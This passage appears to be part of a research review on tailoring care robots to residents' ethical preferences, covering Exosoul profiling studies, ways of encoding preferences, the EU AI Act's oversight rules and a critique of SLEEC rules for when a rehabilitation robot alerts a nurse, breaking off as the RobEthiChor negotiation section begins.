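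The app's users classified themselves as privacy conservatives, unconcerned, fence-sitters or advanced users. Di Ruscio and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict these labels from the other answers, but it did little better than guessing. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, was below 0.65 for every label, where 0.5 is chance. About 96 per cent of users closely resembled someone who had chosen a different label. The researchers concluded that people misjudge their own category. But users may have interpreted the labels differently, since "advanced user" could describe skill or attitude. Either way, asking a care-home resident how much she values privacy would be a poor way to set up her robot.

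The researchers then used software to sort the users into three groups by how similar their answers were. If two users each allow four settings and have three in common, their basic similarity is 3/√(4 × 4), or 0.75. The full formula gives more weight to settings that few people allow. The neural network predicted which new group each user belonged to with AUCs of 0.76 to 0.85. These scores are less impressive than they look because the software had formed the groups from the users' answers, so the network only had to relearn the sorting.

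Exosoul needs general moral questions to be informative, since nobody can answer a separate questionnaire for every app. In Di Ruscio and colleagues' measurements, the full set of questions about the app produced tighter and better separated groups of users than general questions plus six easily generalised ones about the app. These results don't support their conclusion that the latter combination separates users best. Among the subsets of general data, the tightest groups came from the time users had spent on the questionnaire and the app simulator, so a tight group need not have anything to do with ethics.

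Their program, PisaRec, recommends settings based on what similar users chose. When it had half of a user's settings to work from, up to 85 per cent of its recommendations matched her actual choices, and it found up to 73 per cent of the settings she had chosen. With only a tenth of her settings, at most 70 per cent of its recommendations matched, and it found less than 40 per cent of the settings she had chosen. It therefore works better after a user has chosen many of her settings herself. A chosen setting in the data means "allow", so a wrong recommendation would tend to expose information she wanted to keep private.

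### Do moral attitudes predict choices?

In *Exosoul* (2022), Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues extended profiling from privacy to morality in general. They analysed questionnaires from 317 young people at the University of L'Aquila, whose average age was 20.5. The questions measured idealism, relativism, honesty and humility, conscientiousness, Machiavellianism, narcissism and attachment to social norms. Participants rated statements such as "I tend to manipulate others to get my way".

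The software found two groups, which the researchers named "virtuous" (210 people) and "opportunist" (107). A statistical check put 98 per cent of participants back in their original group. The check used the same traits that had defined the groups, so this figure does not measure how well they predict behaviour. The groups were also not very distinct, scoring 0.3 on a measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1.

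Participants also reported how often they used other people's personal information without permission, used unlicensed software or read privacy policies. The paper's summary presents the profiles as predictive of such behaviour, but the project's researchers soon changed their minds. In *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World*, Alfieri, Donati and colleagues (2023) replaced the questionnaire mainly because of its "poor predictive powers". They concluded that labels such as "idealistic" or "Machiavellian" were neither necessary nor sufficient to determine what people would do in particular circumstances. This is a significant failure because participants reported the behaviour themselves in the same questionnaire, and their actual behaviour should be harder to predict.

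Attitudes to privacy itself predict people's choices better. *Towards Usable Privacy Management for IoT TAPs* (2025) sorted people into three groups by their privacy concerns and asked what data they would share with apps for connected devices. The least concerned group was the most willing to share, but its average acceptance was at most 35 per cent for any feature of the scenarios. Data from a single scenario predicted a person's group with a balanced accuracy of 58 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The answers concerned imaginary cases, so they may not match what people do with their own devices.

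These studies suggest that people's attitudes to privacy predict their privacy choices moderately well, while their general moral character predicts them poorly. A care robot's designers would therefore do better to ask a resident about who should help her wash than to measure her conscientiousness.

### Scenarios with reasons

In the 2023 questionnaire, participants read about 13 everyday situations and say what they would do. In one, the ticket machine at a post office breaks down, and a clerk starts writing numbered cards by hand while an untidy line forms. Participants say whether they would stop to help, then rate from 1 to 5 how much each of four things influenced them: the consequences for others, the consequences for themselves, their personal experience and respect for the law.

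Only 88 of the 122 people who began the questionnaire finished it, and they took 26 minutes on average, so it is a lot to ask of a frail resident.

Each scenario was supposed to bring out one of the four reasons. The 76 people who said they would not take fruit from a private park with an open gate gave respect for the law an average score of 4.04, but they gave personal experience 4.01. In another scenario, 14 people said they would not tell an acquaintance about a lie that was damaging her reputation. Alfieri and colleagues attribute this mainly to the participants' concern about the consequences for themselves, which scored 4.36, although personal experience scored 4.43. Personal experience scored highly in almost every scenario, so it reveals little about any one person. The researchers acknowledge this and plan to split personal experience into satisfaction with one's choice and concern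 for one's social image.

This tested the questionnaire, but not whether the answers predict behaviour. A participant can look at her recorded choice and say whether it is right, which is much easier than disputing a personality label such as "opportunist".

### From an answer to a rule

A robot will meet situations that no questionnaire covered, so it needs some way to generalise. In *On Representing Humans’ Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions*, Donati, Assadi and colleagues (2024) borrow the philosophical idea of a disposition, a tendency that appears under the right conditions. Glass is disposed to break when dropped, and a helpful person is disposed to help when somebody needs it.

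They classify scenarios by which of the four reasons are at stake, which gives 2⁴ = 16 categories, and apply a preference from one scenario to all others in its category. This classification is very coarse. In the post-office scenario, only the consequences for others are at stake, so a person who helps the clerk would count as disposed to act in every other scenario in that category, even if acting demanded much more of her.

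The method also needs a check that each answer fits its justification. If someone takes the fruit but says that respect for the law weighed heavily on her choice, the check rejects her answer and the system learns nothing from it. Yet she may have taken the law seriously and decided that something else mattered more. The check would therefore discard answers from people who are torn, whose preferences are the most important for a robot to learn. The 2024 paper assumes that somebody can program the check and leaves that to future work.

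Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026), in *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*, make the model more precise. They describe a setting by true-or-false facts, such as "private property" or "no one observing", and each available action by four scores, one for each of the four reasons. A disposition takes a setting and a list of possible actions and returns the action the person would choose. In the fruit scenario, taking a fruit might score (1, 4, 1, 3) and leaving it (5, 2, 5, 4). If the park is public, the third score for taking a fruit might rise from 1 to 3, because taking it conflicts less with social norms.

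The model requires any two available actions to have different scores. If a robot and a carer would wash a resident equally well, the two options may have the same effect on others, comply equally with social norms and fit her experience equally well. The model can then represent her preference between them only through the score for consequences to herself, and only if whoever assigns the scores recognises that being washed by a machine affects her differently. For simplicity, Donati and colleagues use one set of scores for everybody, but they allow for individual sets. A care robot would need individual sets, since residents disagree about this kind of consequence.

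### One preference written four ways

Suppose a resident decides that a person, not the robot, should help her wash. None of the researchers uses this example, but several methods of writing preferences for a machine could express her decision.

| Method | How the preference might look | If no carer is free |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Help with washing: person only | The designer's default decides |
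| Structured English and temporal logic | The robot never washes her; whenever she needs washing, a person eventually does it | The robot cannot satisfy both statements |
| Ranked values | Being washed today comes first, not being washed by the robot second | The robot washes her |
| Rule drafted with a language model | It is undignified for the robot to wash a resident who has asked for a person; importance 5 out of 5 | The planner compares costs |

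A setting is the easiest to understand. The resident or a relative can choose it from a menu and change it later. But it covers only what the designer thought to include. For example, "person only" doesn't specify whether the robot may hold a towel or must leave the room.

De Sanctis and colleagues describe catalogues of standard sentence patterns for robot missions. A user writes a mission in restricted English, and software translates it into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Let r mean that the robot is washing the resident, p that a person is washing her, and n that she needs washing. Her preference then becomes

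G ¬r and G (n → F p),

where G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not", → means "if … then" and F means "at some later or present moment". The first formula alone is not enough, because a robot that ignored her completely would satisfy it. The second has no deadline, so it would permit a wait until evening.

A small change in wording can change what a rule permits. A relative might write that the robot must not wash her until a person does, or ¬r U p, where U means "until". This would allow the robot to take over as soon as a carer had started. The same operator is useful for handback, because a rule such as "Once washing starts, the robot stays out of the room until she is dressed" specifies when the robot may return. A menu setting would probably leave that out. Software can then check a planned sequence of actions against the formula, provided the robot's sensors can detect whether she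 is dressed.

Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, state values in temporal logic and rank them. The robot compares plans by the most important values first and considers less important ones only to break ties. Suppose the resident's values, in order of importance, are that somebody washes her today, that the robot does not do it, and that the washing happens before breakfast.

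| Plan | Washed today | Not by the robot | Before breakfast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot washes her at eight | Yes | No | Yes |
| A carer washes her at ten | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nobody washes her | No | Yes | No |

The carer's visit at ten is the best plan because it satisfies the first two values. If no carer is available all day, the robot washes her, but if she had ranked her first two values the other way round, nobody would. The ranking makes the fallback explicit, so whoever helps her set up the profile should ask what she would want on a day when no carer can come.

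Grandi and colleagues assume a single robot whose actions always have their expected effects in a known environment. But when a robot requests a carer, it is uncertain when or whether she will come. Their method can specify who should wash the resident, but the robot would still need something like Friday's calculation to decide how long to wait.

### Rules drafted with a language model

*Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) presents a prototype that uses a large language model to turn broad principles into rules for a planning program. Its three example domains are elderly care, self-driving vehicles, and firefighting or rescue.

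The user supplies a formal description of the task, the starting situation and principles such as privacy or beneficence (doing good to others). The language model drafts rules in ordinary language and explains them. The user can add, delete or change rules, and rates how important each good or bad feature is from 1 to 5. The model then converts the rules into code. After the user checks the code, the system translates it into costs for the robot's actions. A conventional planner produces two plans, one with the ethical rules and one without, and displays them side by side.

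The side-by-side comparison lets people judge what a rule does without understanding the code. A resident's daughter who might miss a mistake in a formula would notice that the robot was still due to wash her mother on Tuesday.

In an earlier evaluation of the method, the generated rules scored 0.82 on a measure of similarity in meaning, and code generation succeeded 82.2 per cent of the time. The similarity score can't show that a rule is morally right or that the resident would accept it. Two sentences with opposite meanings can still score as very similar if they differ only by the word "not".

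Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that users currently need to understand planning languages, which most of the intended users do not. Costs also have the same weakness as the moral penalty in Friday's case. A resident who rates her wish five out of five may believe that she has forbidden the robot to wash her, but it may still do so if the alternatives have higher costs.

For a firm wish like this one, a setting backed by a checked formula seems best. Ranked values are better where several wishes may conflict. The language model could help by drafting either and asking about cases the resident had not considered, as long as she or someone she trusts approves the result. Donati, Assadi and colleagues also suggest adapting SLEEC rules to personal ethics.

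### Is existing adjustable autonomy static?

In their 2024 roadmap, De Sanctis and colleagues argue that existing approaches to adjustable autonomy are "static and lack flexibility". They say most systems move between predefined levels, and only a few take account of users' preferences. They want systems that adapt to each user's moral values while running. For example, a user might disclose personal information for some advantage only if she can later decide when and how to destroy the information.

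The criticism is broadly fair, but Electric Elves is an exception on both counts. Twenty-four years earlier, Friday already calculated when to transfer a decision based on the situation, and soon afterwards its users could reserve decisions for themselves. Friday had no way to record why a decision mattered to its user, or to carry her wishes over to another machine. HALO's proposal is new mainly in those two respects.

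Predefined levels also have an advantage that the roadmap does not discuss: a carer can learn three levels and know which one the robot is in. If the robot's autonomy varies continuously with each resident's profile, a carer looking after 20 residents may not know what it will do next. The profile can be as detailed as a resident likes, but it should probably produce few transfers, and they should be easy to recognise.

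Melis, de Sanctis and Inverardi (2025) develop the idea into a proposed framework in *Hybrid Autonomy*. They treat autonomy as a changing balance between machine and human control, which a system adjusts to suit the context and the user's soft ethics. They mention personal assistants and care robots as applications. They ask how to personalise such systems and how personalisation affects trust and people's ability to understand the system's ethical behaviour. The framework sets a direction for HALO's successors but does not settle how much evidence of a preference should be required to shift control.

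### When the profile is wrong

According to *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), designers cannot list in advance all the circumstances and points of view that affect soft-ethical choices. Users cannot either. A resident may sincerely record that she wants a person, not a robot, to wash her, while picturing the nurse she has known for years. If a young man from an agency comes instead, she might prefer the robot.

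Small details can change a person's choice even in a simple scenario. Donati and colleagues point out that some people who would not pick fruit in a private park might do so if they saw more fruit rotting on the ground. A questionnaire cannot cover every such detail, so the roadmap recommends starting with a default profile, letting the user customise it, and then refining it from her behaviour. It also warns that "a description of who we are, even a wrong one, becomes operational".

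A system that learns from behaviour can also mistake a forced choice for a change in preference. Suppose the home is short of staff for a month and the resident lets the robot wash her. The system might conclude that she no longer objects, when she only preferred it to not being washed. The dispositional model would assume that the shortage had changed her behaviour but not her underlying preference, just as it assumes that a kind person who becomes irritable under stress is still kind. But it could miss a real change of mind. The data are the same in both cases, so the robot has to ask her.

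A sensible rule would make it easier to pass control to a person than to return it to the robot. If she asks for a person today, the robot should hand over control immediately. If the system infers that she has become willing to let the robot wash her, it should change nothing until she confirms it. A mistaken inference leads to a machine touching her against her will, which is worse than taking up a carer's time with an unnecessary handover. The rule also reduces the harm from an inaccurate profile, because her present refusal always overrides it.

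A profile may also contain wishes that other people should not have to satisfy. Donati and colleagues accept that their tools would serve users with opposing values, and compare this with a free press, which is valuable whatever people publish. They rely on hard ethics to set the limits. For example, a care home may not be free to act on a resident's refusal of carers of a particular ethnicity. The home has to decide more of these cases itself where the law is weaker.

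### What a profile reveals

*The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems* describes two self-driving cars competing for a parking space. The nearer car would normally take it, but the passenger in the other car is in poor health and has allowed her car to disclose this. The profile of the passenger in the nearer car includes generosity towards people in poor health, so his car gives up the space.

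The essay presents this as a modern version of a "disabled on board" sign, but a driver chooses whether to display a sign, and a sign doesn't create a searchable record. The arrangement also rewards people for disclosing an illness or inventing one. Requiring proof to prevent cheating would make passengers reveal even more.

A resident's wish about washing can be just as revealing, since it may reflect religious belief, a past assault or a medical device she finds embarrassing. The robot can call a carer without knowing the reason, but a system needs the reason to generalise to new situations. It cannot work out from the instruction about washing alone whether she would also object to the robot helping her dress. Exosoul's questionnaires collect reasons for this purpose from anonymous participants, but a working profile has to be attached to a particular person.

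One solution is to store the reasons on a device that the resident controls and send the robot only instructions. For some people, it would be even better to record no reasons and have the robot ask about dressing separately. The robot would then ask more questions but hold less information about them.

### What the EU AI Act allows and requires

Inferring what a resident wants from her face or voice raises a legal problem as well. Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act does not count physical states such as pain or fatigue as emotions, so a car may still check whether its driver is sleepy.

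A nursing home is a workplace for its carers but a home for its residents, so the ban would probably prevent a robot from judging whether a carer was irritated, but not from detecting a resident's distress. Outside the banned settings, the Act classes emotion recognition from biometric data, such as faces and voices, as high-risk. A robot that only records a resident's spoken refusal is not inferring an emotion, which is another reason to rely on what she says.

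Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard its output, and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In a nursing home, for example, a carer assigned to oversee a robot would need to have learned how it decides when to call her.

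The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties in the high-risk uses it lists, including emotion recognition. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Under that timetable, a home that bought a distress-detecting robot in late 2026 would not yet have to meet the oversight requirements.

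Article 14 gives powers to the people who oversee the robot, who would normally be staff, so even in full force it would not give the resident what HALO proposes. A carer could stop the robot from washing a resident, but the article does not require the robot to call a carer when the resident would rather be washed by a person.

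## A care robot that calls the nurse when its ethical rules require it

Designers can give a robot a rule to call for human help, whether or not the law requires it. The SLEEC@run.time software makes a robot follow SLEEC rules while it works, and several rules in its main example involve a nurse. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* sets this example in an imagined rehabilitation centre, where a humanoid robot helps patients with diabetes keep to a strict diet and exercise programme. The robot shows them exercises, counts their repetitions with its camera, brings their meals and receives data such as heart rate and glucose from their smartwatches.

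### Where the rules come from

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) introduced SLEEC rules and a method for writing them. Its example is a robot that helps people dress at home. The designers begin with a list of principles. Seven come from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who did not rank them. Others, such as privacy and autonomy, come from law, professional codes and custom.

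A robot cannot act directly on "autonomy", so the designers choose something concrete to stand for it, such as the user's consent. They link this to something the robot can do, such as recognise speech. This gives them simple rules, such as opening the curtains when the user tells the robot to. They then look for cases in which a rule would do harm. Open curtains expose a user who is undressed, so they add an exception that makes the robot refuse. Refusing may be worse for her if she is highly distressed, so they add an exception to the exception. They continue until nobody raises a new concern.

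The method also affects how a robot should call for help. The dressing robot can contact a human support team by voice or video. One early rule lets it make a video call about a distressed user only if she is fully dressed, because the call would otherwise show her undressed to a stranger.

Townsend and colleagues want users, carers, health practitioners, lawyers and ethicists to be consulted on the rules, because consultation makes the rules legitimate even if it doesn't produce agreement. They also accept that nobody can list every circumstance that might matter, so a set of rules can be free of known problems without being complete.

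### If, then, unless

A SLEEC rule with two exceptions has this form, where each C is a condition and each O is an obligation:

IF C₀ THEN O₀,
UNLESS C₁ IN WHICH CASE O₁,
UNLESS C₂ IN WHICH CASE O₂.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translated this form into logic. They start with the word "unless", which specifies only what happens when the exception does not hold. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" seems to imply that she won't attend if she is in Rome, but the speaker can add, without contradiction, that she may then join remotely. The words after "in which case" therefore have to specify what happens when the exception does hold.

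Troquard and colleagues treat each exception as an exception to the one before it. This turns the rule into three separate statements:

- If C₀ holds and C₁ does not, the robot must do O₀.
- If C₀ and C₁ hold and C₂ does not, it must do O₁.
- If C₀, C₁ and C₂ all hold, it must do O₂.

An exception therefore applies only if all the earlier conditions hold and the next condition, if any, does not. The results for the curtains are as follows.

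| User who asks for open curtains | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Dressed, whether distressed or not | Opens them |
| Undressed and not highly distressed | Keeps them closed and explains why |
| Undressed and highly distressed | Opens them |

The same words can be read another way. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, the robot follows the outermost exception whose condition is true. If each new exception wraps around the whole rule before it, the outermost exception is the last one written, and it can apply even when the conditions of earlier exceptions are false. Both readings give the same results for the curtains, so the difference is easy to miss.

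In *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) use a rule for a firefighting drone on which the two readings do give different results. When its camera starts, the drone sounds an alarm, unless a person is nearby, in which case it flies home, unless the temperature is above 35°C, in which case it has no obligation. Suppose nobody is nearby and it is 40°C. On Troquard and colleagues' reading, the drone sounds the alarm because the first exception does not hold. On the other reading, it has no obligation because the last exception holds.

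SLEEC@run.time uses Troquard and colleagues' reading. The team's online summary, GSSI Robotics' *Ethics Assurance Process*, is less clear. Its text gives precedence to the last true exception, which fits the other reading, but the code on the same page also requires the earlier conditions to hold. Someone who wrote a rule from the text alone could expect the robot to call a nurse when it would not.

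### From sensors to obligations

The designers sort the ethically relevant states of the robot and its surroundings into three regions. In the ethics-respectful region, no SLEEC rule applies. In the ethics-critical region, the conditions of at least one rule hold, and the robot can correct the situation by carrying out the rule's obligation. In the ethics-disregarding region, the robot's behaviour is unacceptable and it cannot recover, because it has no rules, its rules miss something important, or it fails to do what they require.

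The term "critical" can be misleading, because it also covers routine situations. The robot is in the ethics-critical region from when a patient is ready for lunch until it delivers the meal. A more serious difficulty is that the robot cannot tell respectful states from disregarding ones when no rule applies. For example, a patient who keeps exercising on a sore knee without complaining triggers no rule. The designers count such a state as respectful because they assume the rules are complete, but Townsend and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that any set of rules is complete.

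The software keeps the robot's behaviour within the rules through a loop that engineers often use for systems that adapt to their surroundings:

- **Monitor.** One component turns sensor data into conditions that are true or false. A room at 26°C or more, for example, counts as too warm.
- **Analyse and plan.** When a condition changes, a second component runs the rules and lists the resulting obligations.
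- **Execute.** A third component translates the obligations into tasks. The robot's own software carries these out, and they override whatever it had planned.

The designers write the rules as an abstract state machine, a precise description of a program that a computer can check and run. They can check, for example, that the robot never has to open and close the door at the same time. They can also replace the rules while the robot is working, without changing the rest of its software.

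According to De Sanctis and colleagues, SLEEC rules differ from ethical profiles because they express socially recognised norms rather than one person's preferences. But a rule can refer to a preference. For example, the rehabilitation robot closes the door for a patient who cares about privacy, and it does not encourage one who prefers to exercise in silence. Troquard and colleagues describe a queue in which a person with a disability can go ahead of someone with an earlier number, provided both have agreed to such swaps. An ethical profile could supply the facts needed to apply these rules.

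### Which rules bring in a nurse

The rehabilitation robot has nine rules, which contain 23 clauses in all. A nurse appears at six points in four of the rules.

| Rule | Situation | What the robot does | What it leaves to the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1b | The room is too warm for training, but the patient refuses to have the door open | Closes the door and alerts the nurse | How to make training possible |
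| S2 | The patient has stopped early, and still has a physical problem after encouragement | Suspends the session and alerts the nurse | Whether he can continue |
| S4 | A patient with low glucose asks for food between meals | Gives him an approved snack and informs the nurse | Nothing |
| S5 | The patient is asleep at mealtime and the robot cannot wake him within five minutes | Alerts the nurse | Whether and how to wake him |
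| S5 | He is in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams | Lets him sleep and informs the nurse | Nothing, unless she decides to step in |
| S5 | He is in REM sleep and at risk of low blood sugar | Alerts the nurse | How to treat him |

The designers distinguish requests for immediate help from routine notifications, which is presumably the difference between "alert" and "inform". Neither message gives the nurse control unless the robot also stops making the decision and leaves it to her. When she learns about the snack, the patient already has it, so there is no handover. When the robot suspends a session, it leaves her to decide whether the patient can continue. This is a handover in practice, but the software does not record it as one and has no step in which she accepts control.

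Sometimes the robot can simply inform the nurse instead of handing control to her. If it needed her approval for every snack, a patient whose glucose was falling would have to wait for her. The snack is already on his approved diet, so there is little for her to decide. She needs the information mainly because it may affect his later treatment.

### A patient in pain

Rule S2 applies during training when the patient is not exercising. Normally, the robot lets him rest for a minute and then shows him the next exercise. The rule's exceptions produce these results.

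| Too few repetitions | Already encouraged | Physical problem | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Shows the next exercise after a minute |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Encourages him |
| Yes | Yes | No | Asks him on its screen how to proceed |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspends the session and alerts the nurse |

Suppose a patient hurts his knee on the sixth of ten jumping jacks and stops. The robot first encourages him to do the other four. Because he has now been encouraged, the robot alerts the nurse the next time the software runs the rules. The delay may last only a few seconds, but the encouragement could persuade him to continue on an injured knee.

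The rule works less well for a more determined patient. If he hurts his knee on the sixth jumping jack but completes all ten, he has done enough, so the robot waits a minute and shows him push-ups. S2 does not apply while he keeps exercising, and the robot will not alert the nurse under it until he falls short on an exercise and has received encouragement. If he complains of tiredness, another rule, S2a, has the robot encourage him unless he prefers silence.

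The designers deliberately have the robot encourage the patient before asking what is wrong, so that its response is proportionate. They argue that this avoids unnecessary interruptions and helps distinguish a lack of motivation from a physical problem. This makes sense if the robot can learn about the problem only by asking. If the patient still does not move after encouragement, the robot asks what is wrong, and he says that his knee hurts. But if the robot already has information about the knee, it no longer needs to make this distinction. The robot also never asks a patient who completes his repetitions what is wrong.

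The designers leave severe physical problems to the robot's main mission logic, the software that runs the training programme. This division is reasonable, since calling for help when a patient collapses doesn't require an ethical argument. But it leaves out moderate problems like the knee, which S2 is supposed to cover.

The division also depends on which software takes priority. Tasks from the SLEEC rules override tasks that the robot has already planned. If the mission logic has just planned a call for help, and S2 then requires the robot to encourage the patient, the encouragement could displace the call. The designers would have to protect emergency tasks from being overridden, or suspend the rules in an emergency.

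On the other reading of "unless", S2 would work much better without any change to its wording. The nurse clause comes last, so the robot would alert the nurse whenever a patient was not exercising and had a physical problem. On the reading that the software uses, a separate rule would be safer:

IF the patient has a physical problem THEN suspend the session AND alert the nurse.

S2 would then need an extra condition at the start, limiting it to patients without a physical problem. The robot runs all its rules at once, so without this condition it could urge a patient to continue while telling him that the session was over.

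### Low blood sugar at lunchtime

The same logic has stranger results in S5, which applies at mealtime, from 12.30 to 1 pm, when the patient is not yet ready to eat. If he is awake, the robot reminds him to eat. If he is asleep, it gently wakes him, unless he is in REM sleep, in which case it lets him sleep and informs the nurse. If he is in REM sleep and also at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), it alerts the nurse instead.

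| Patient at risk of hypoglycaemia | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Awake but not ready to eat | Reminds him to eat |
| Asleep, but not in REM sleep | Gently wakes him, and alerts the nurse if this fails within five minutes |
| In REM sleep | Alerts the nurse at once |

Whether the nurse learns immediately that a patient is in danger therefore depends on whether the patient is dreaming. The rule is coherent as a chain of exceptions, because the last clause specifies when the robot may not simply let a patient sleep and is unnecessary when the robot is already waking the patient. But a nurse who read "unless the user is at risk of hypoglycaemia, in which case alert the nurse" would probably expect an alert in all three cases.

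Reminding a patient with low blood sugar to eat is sensible if he is alert. But low blood sugar can make people confused, and S5 doesn't specify what the robot should do if he ignores the reminder. Also, if the software mistakes REM sleep for lighter sleep, the robot may spend five minutes trying to wake the patient before it alerts the nurse.

Outside mealtimes, S4 covers low glucose only if the patient asks for food. A patient whose glucose falls at four in the afternoon and who doesn't ask for food has to rely on the mission logic. The robot may well call somebody, since its designers say it can alert staff when the smartwatch data look abnormal. But the SLEEC rules would then cover a dangerous drop in blood sugar only when the patient is dreaming, at mealtimes, or when the patient asks for food, and other software would cover it the rest of the time. A single rule for low blood sugar,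 with no condition about sleep or mealtimes, would be easier to check.

### Who reviewed the rules

The designers interviewed four experts about whether the rules were clear, complete and correct. All four worked in computing, on subjects such as logic, software testing and privacy, according to GSSI Robotics' *Replication Package*. The team chose them partly because they were available and had worked with it before. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and the team revised the rules between interviews.

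The experts found the rules generally clear and correct, and made useful changes. One proposed S2a, on patients who complain of being tired, and another refined it. They disagreed about the rule that stops the robot from sharing medical data without consent. Two thought it protected the patient's autonomy, while a third thought it only met a legal requirement. The designers agreed with the third.

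But none of the four interviewees was a nurse, a doctor or a patient, although Townsend and colleagues' method calls for users and health practitioners to take part. A physiotherapist would be more likely than a logician to ask what happens when a patient finishes his exercises and then reports pain. The interviews show that specialists in SLEEC rules found these rules well made, but they are weaker evidence that the rules suit a rehabilitation centre.

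Software can find some gaps in a robot's rules once somebody has described what must not happen. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* describes a tool called LEGOS-SLEEC, which checks whether a set of rules allows unwanted behaviour or blocks needed behaviour. This kind of check exposed the gap for unresponsive users in the ALMI robot's rule on emergency calls. The remedy was to let a lack of assent block the call only if the person is responsive. The robot must therefore be able to tell whether she is responsive, for example by asking if she is all right.

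Another check found a conflict between two of ALMI's rules. One barred the robot from making an emergency call for several minutes if a user fell and did not assent to the call, while the other required it to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. The suggested solution shortens the ban to one minute. A nurse could use the same kind of tool on S2 by entering "a patient in pain is shown another exercise" as something to prevent. The tool can search far more combinations of conditions than she can, but she still has to identify what to prevent.

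### The tests

The designers tested the software on 750 cases, generated with random values for the conditions in the rules. They worked out in advance which obligations the rules implied in each case, and the software produced the expected obligations in all 750. This is strong evidence that it executes the rules correctly. If the cases are independent, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its error rate for similar cases is about 0.4 per cent.

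The test cannot detect a bad rule, because the rules determine the expected answer. If a patient with an injured knee had completed his repetitions, the correct result in this test would be to show him the next exercise.

S1, which governs the start of training, seems to contain a real example. When a patient is ready, the robot greets him and starts the session. If he cares about privacy, it closes the door first. If the room is also too warm, it asks permission to keep the door open, unless "permission was not asked", in which case it does nothing. Taken literally, this means the robot asks only if it has already asked, so it would never ask for the first time. The patient would wait indefinitely, and S1b, which alerts the nurse if he refuses, could never apply.

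The word "not" is almost certainly a mistake, since the rule works without it, and the software may well contain the intended version. But the faulty wording appears in both the paper and the replication package, even after three of the four experts had suggested changes to S1. Random tests would not reveal the problem, because they can set "permission asked" to true even if the robot could never have reached that state by itself.

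The software took 76.1 milliseconds on average, and never more than 104, to deliver an obligation to the robot after a simulated change in conditions. Running the rules took only 1.7 milliseconds of this, and passing data between programs took most of the rest. In these tests, a small wheeled robot with a cheap computer simulated the conditions and received the obligations, while the enforcement software ran on a separate workstation.

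They then ran 5,500 tests on 110 artificial sets of rules, each with 10 to 60 rules and up to 1,200 clauses. The time needed to run the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses roughly quadrupled the time. For about half of the sets, it stayed below 300 milliseconds. The largest realistic example the designers found, a set of 39 rules for a car, would take about 15 milliseconds. A care home could therefore add many more rules without a noticeable delay, and a tenth of a second hardly matters when a nurse may take several minutes to arrive.

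The designers tried rule S2 on ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics. The robot showed jumping jacks and push-ups to a user, asked on its screen how to proceed, and suspended the session. The trial demonstrated that the software can control a real robot, but it covered only one rule and did not measure whether a nurse noticed an alert, how soon she came, or whether she knew what to do. The ARI version also lacks time limits, so it cannot yet apply the five-minute limit in S5.

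### After the alert

None of the nine rules covers what the robot should do while it waits for the nurse. They contain no condition for whether she has seen the alert, is on her way or is too busy to come. The only deadline, in S5, is for waking the patient. The robot fulfills its obligation by alerting the nurse, even if she never responds. The designers describe fulfilling an obligation as returning the robot to the ethics-respectful region, but sending the alert does not improve the patient's knee.

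Electric Elves had to calculate what to do about people who did not answer, and this robot needs at least a simple plan for the same problem. The rule language could express part of one. It allows an obligation to have a deadline and a fallback, so the designers could write:

Get the nurse's confirmation WITHIN 2 minutes OTHERWISE alert the physician.

The fallback cannot have its own deadline, so a third attempt would need another rule. The robot would also need a way to receive the nurse's confirmation, such as a button on her phone.

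The rules do not cover resuming a suspended session either. The designers expect the nurse to check whether the patient's problem affects the rest of the session, but no condition in S2 depends on her decision. If the patient rests his knee and the robot no longer detects a problem, S2 requires the robot to ask him how to proceed, because he is still not exercising, has done too few repetitions and has already received encouragement. If he chooses to continue, the session could start again before the nurse arrives.

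If the nurse examines the patient and finds him fit, but the robot still registers a physical problem, S2 requires the session to stay suspended. Her judgement can end the suspension only if it somehow changes what the robot detects.

Resuming without the nurse is less of a problem when the robot stopped because the room was too warm. In S1, once the temperature drops below 26°C, the robot greets the patient, closes the door and starts the session. Nobody needs to approve this, because the heat was the only reason for stopping and a thermometer can show that the room has cooled. But when a patient has an injured knee, the robot stops to get the nurse's judgement, and not detecting a problem doesn't replace that judgement.

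A short rule could deal with this. If the session is suspended and the nurse has cleared the patient, the robot should ask him whether he wants to continue. Until then, the other training rules should not apply to him. The nurse would decide whether the patient is fit to exercise, but he would still choose whether to do so.

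## RobEthiChor: robots that negotiate when their users' ethics differ

The rehabilitation robot's rules deal with one patient at a time. But if two robots bring two patients to the same lift, only one patient can go first, even if each robot respects its own patient's wishes. *RobEthiChor*, from the group behind Exosoul, describes software that lets two robots settle such a dispute by negotiating based on their users' ethical profiles. The paper appeared online in October 2025 and in a 2026 journal volume.

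The designers imagine an airport where robots guide passengers in wheelchairs. Alice, an athlete, has injured her leg. Bob is elderly and his flight is about to leave. They arrive at a lift that holds only one wheelchair and its robot.

### How the robots reach an agreement

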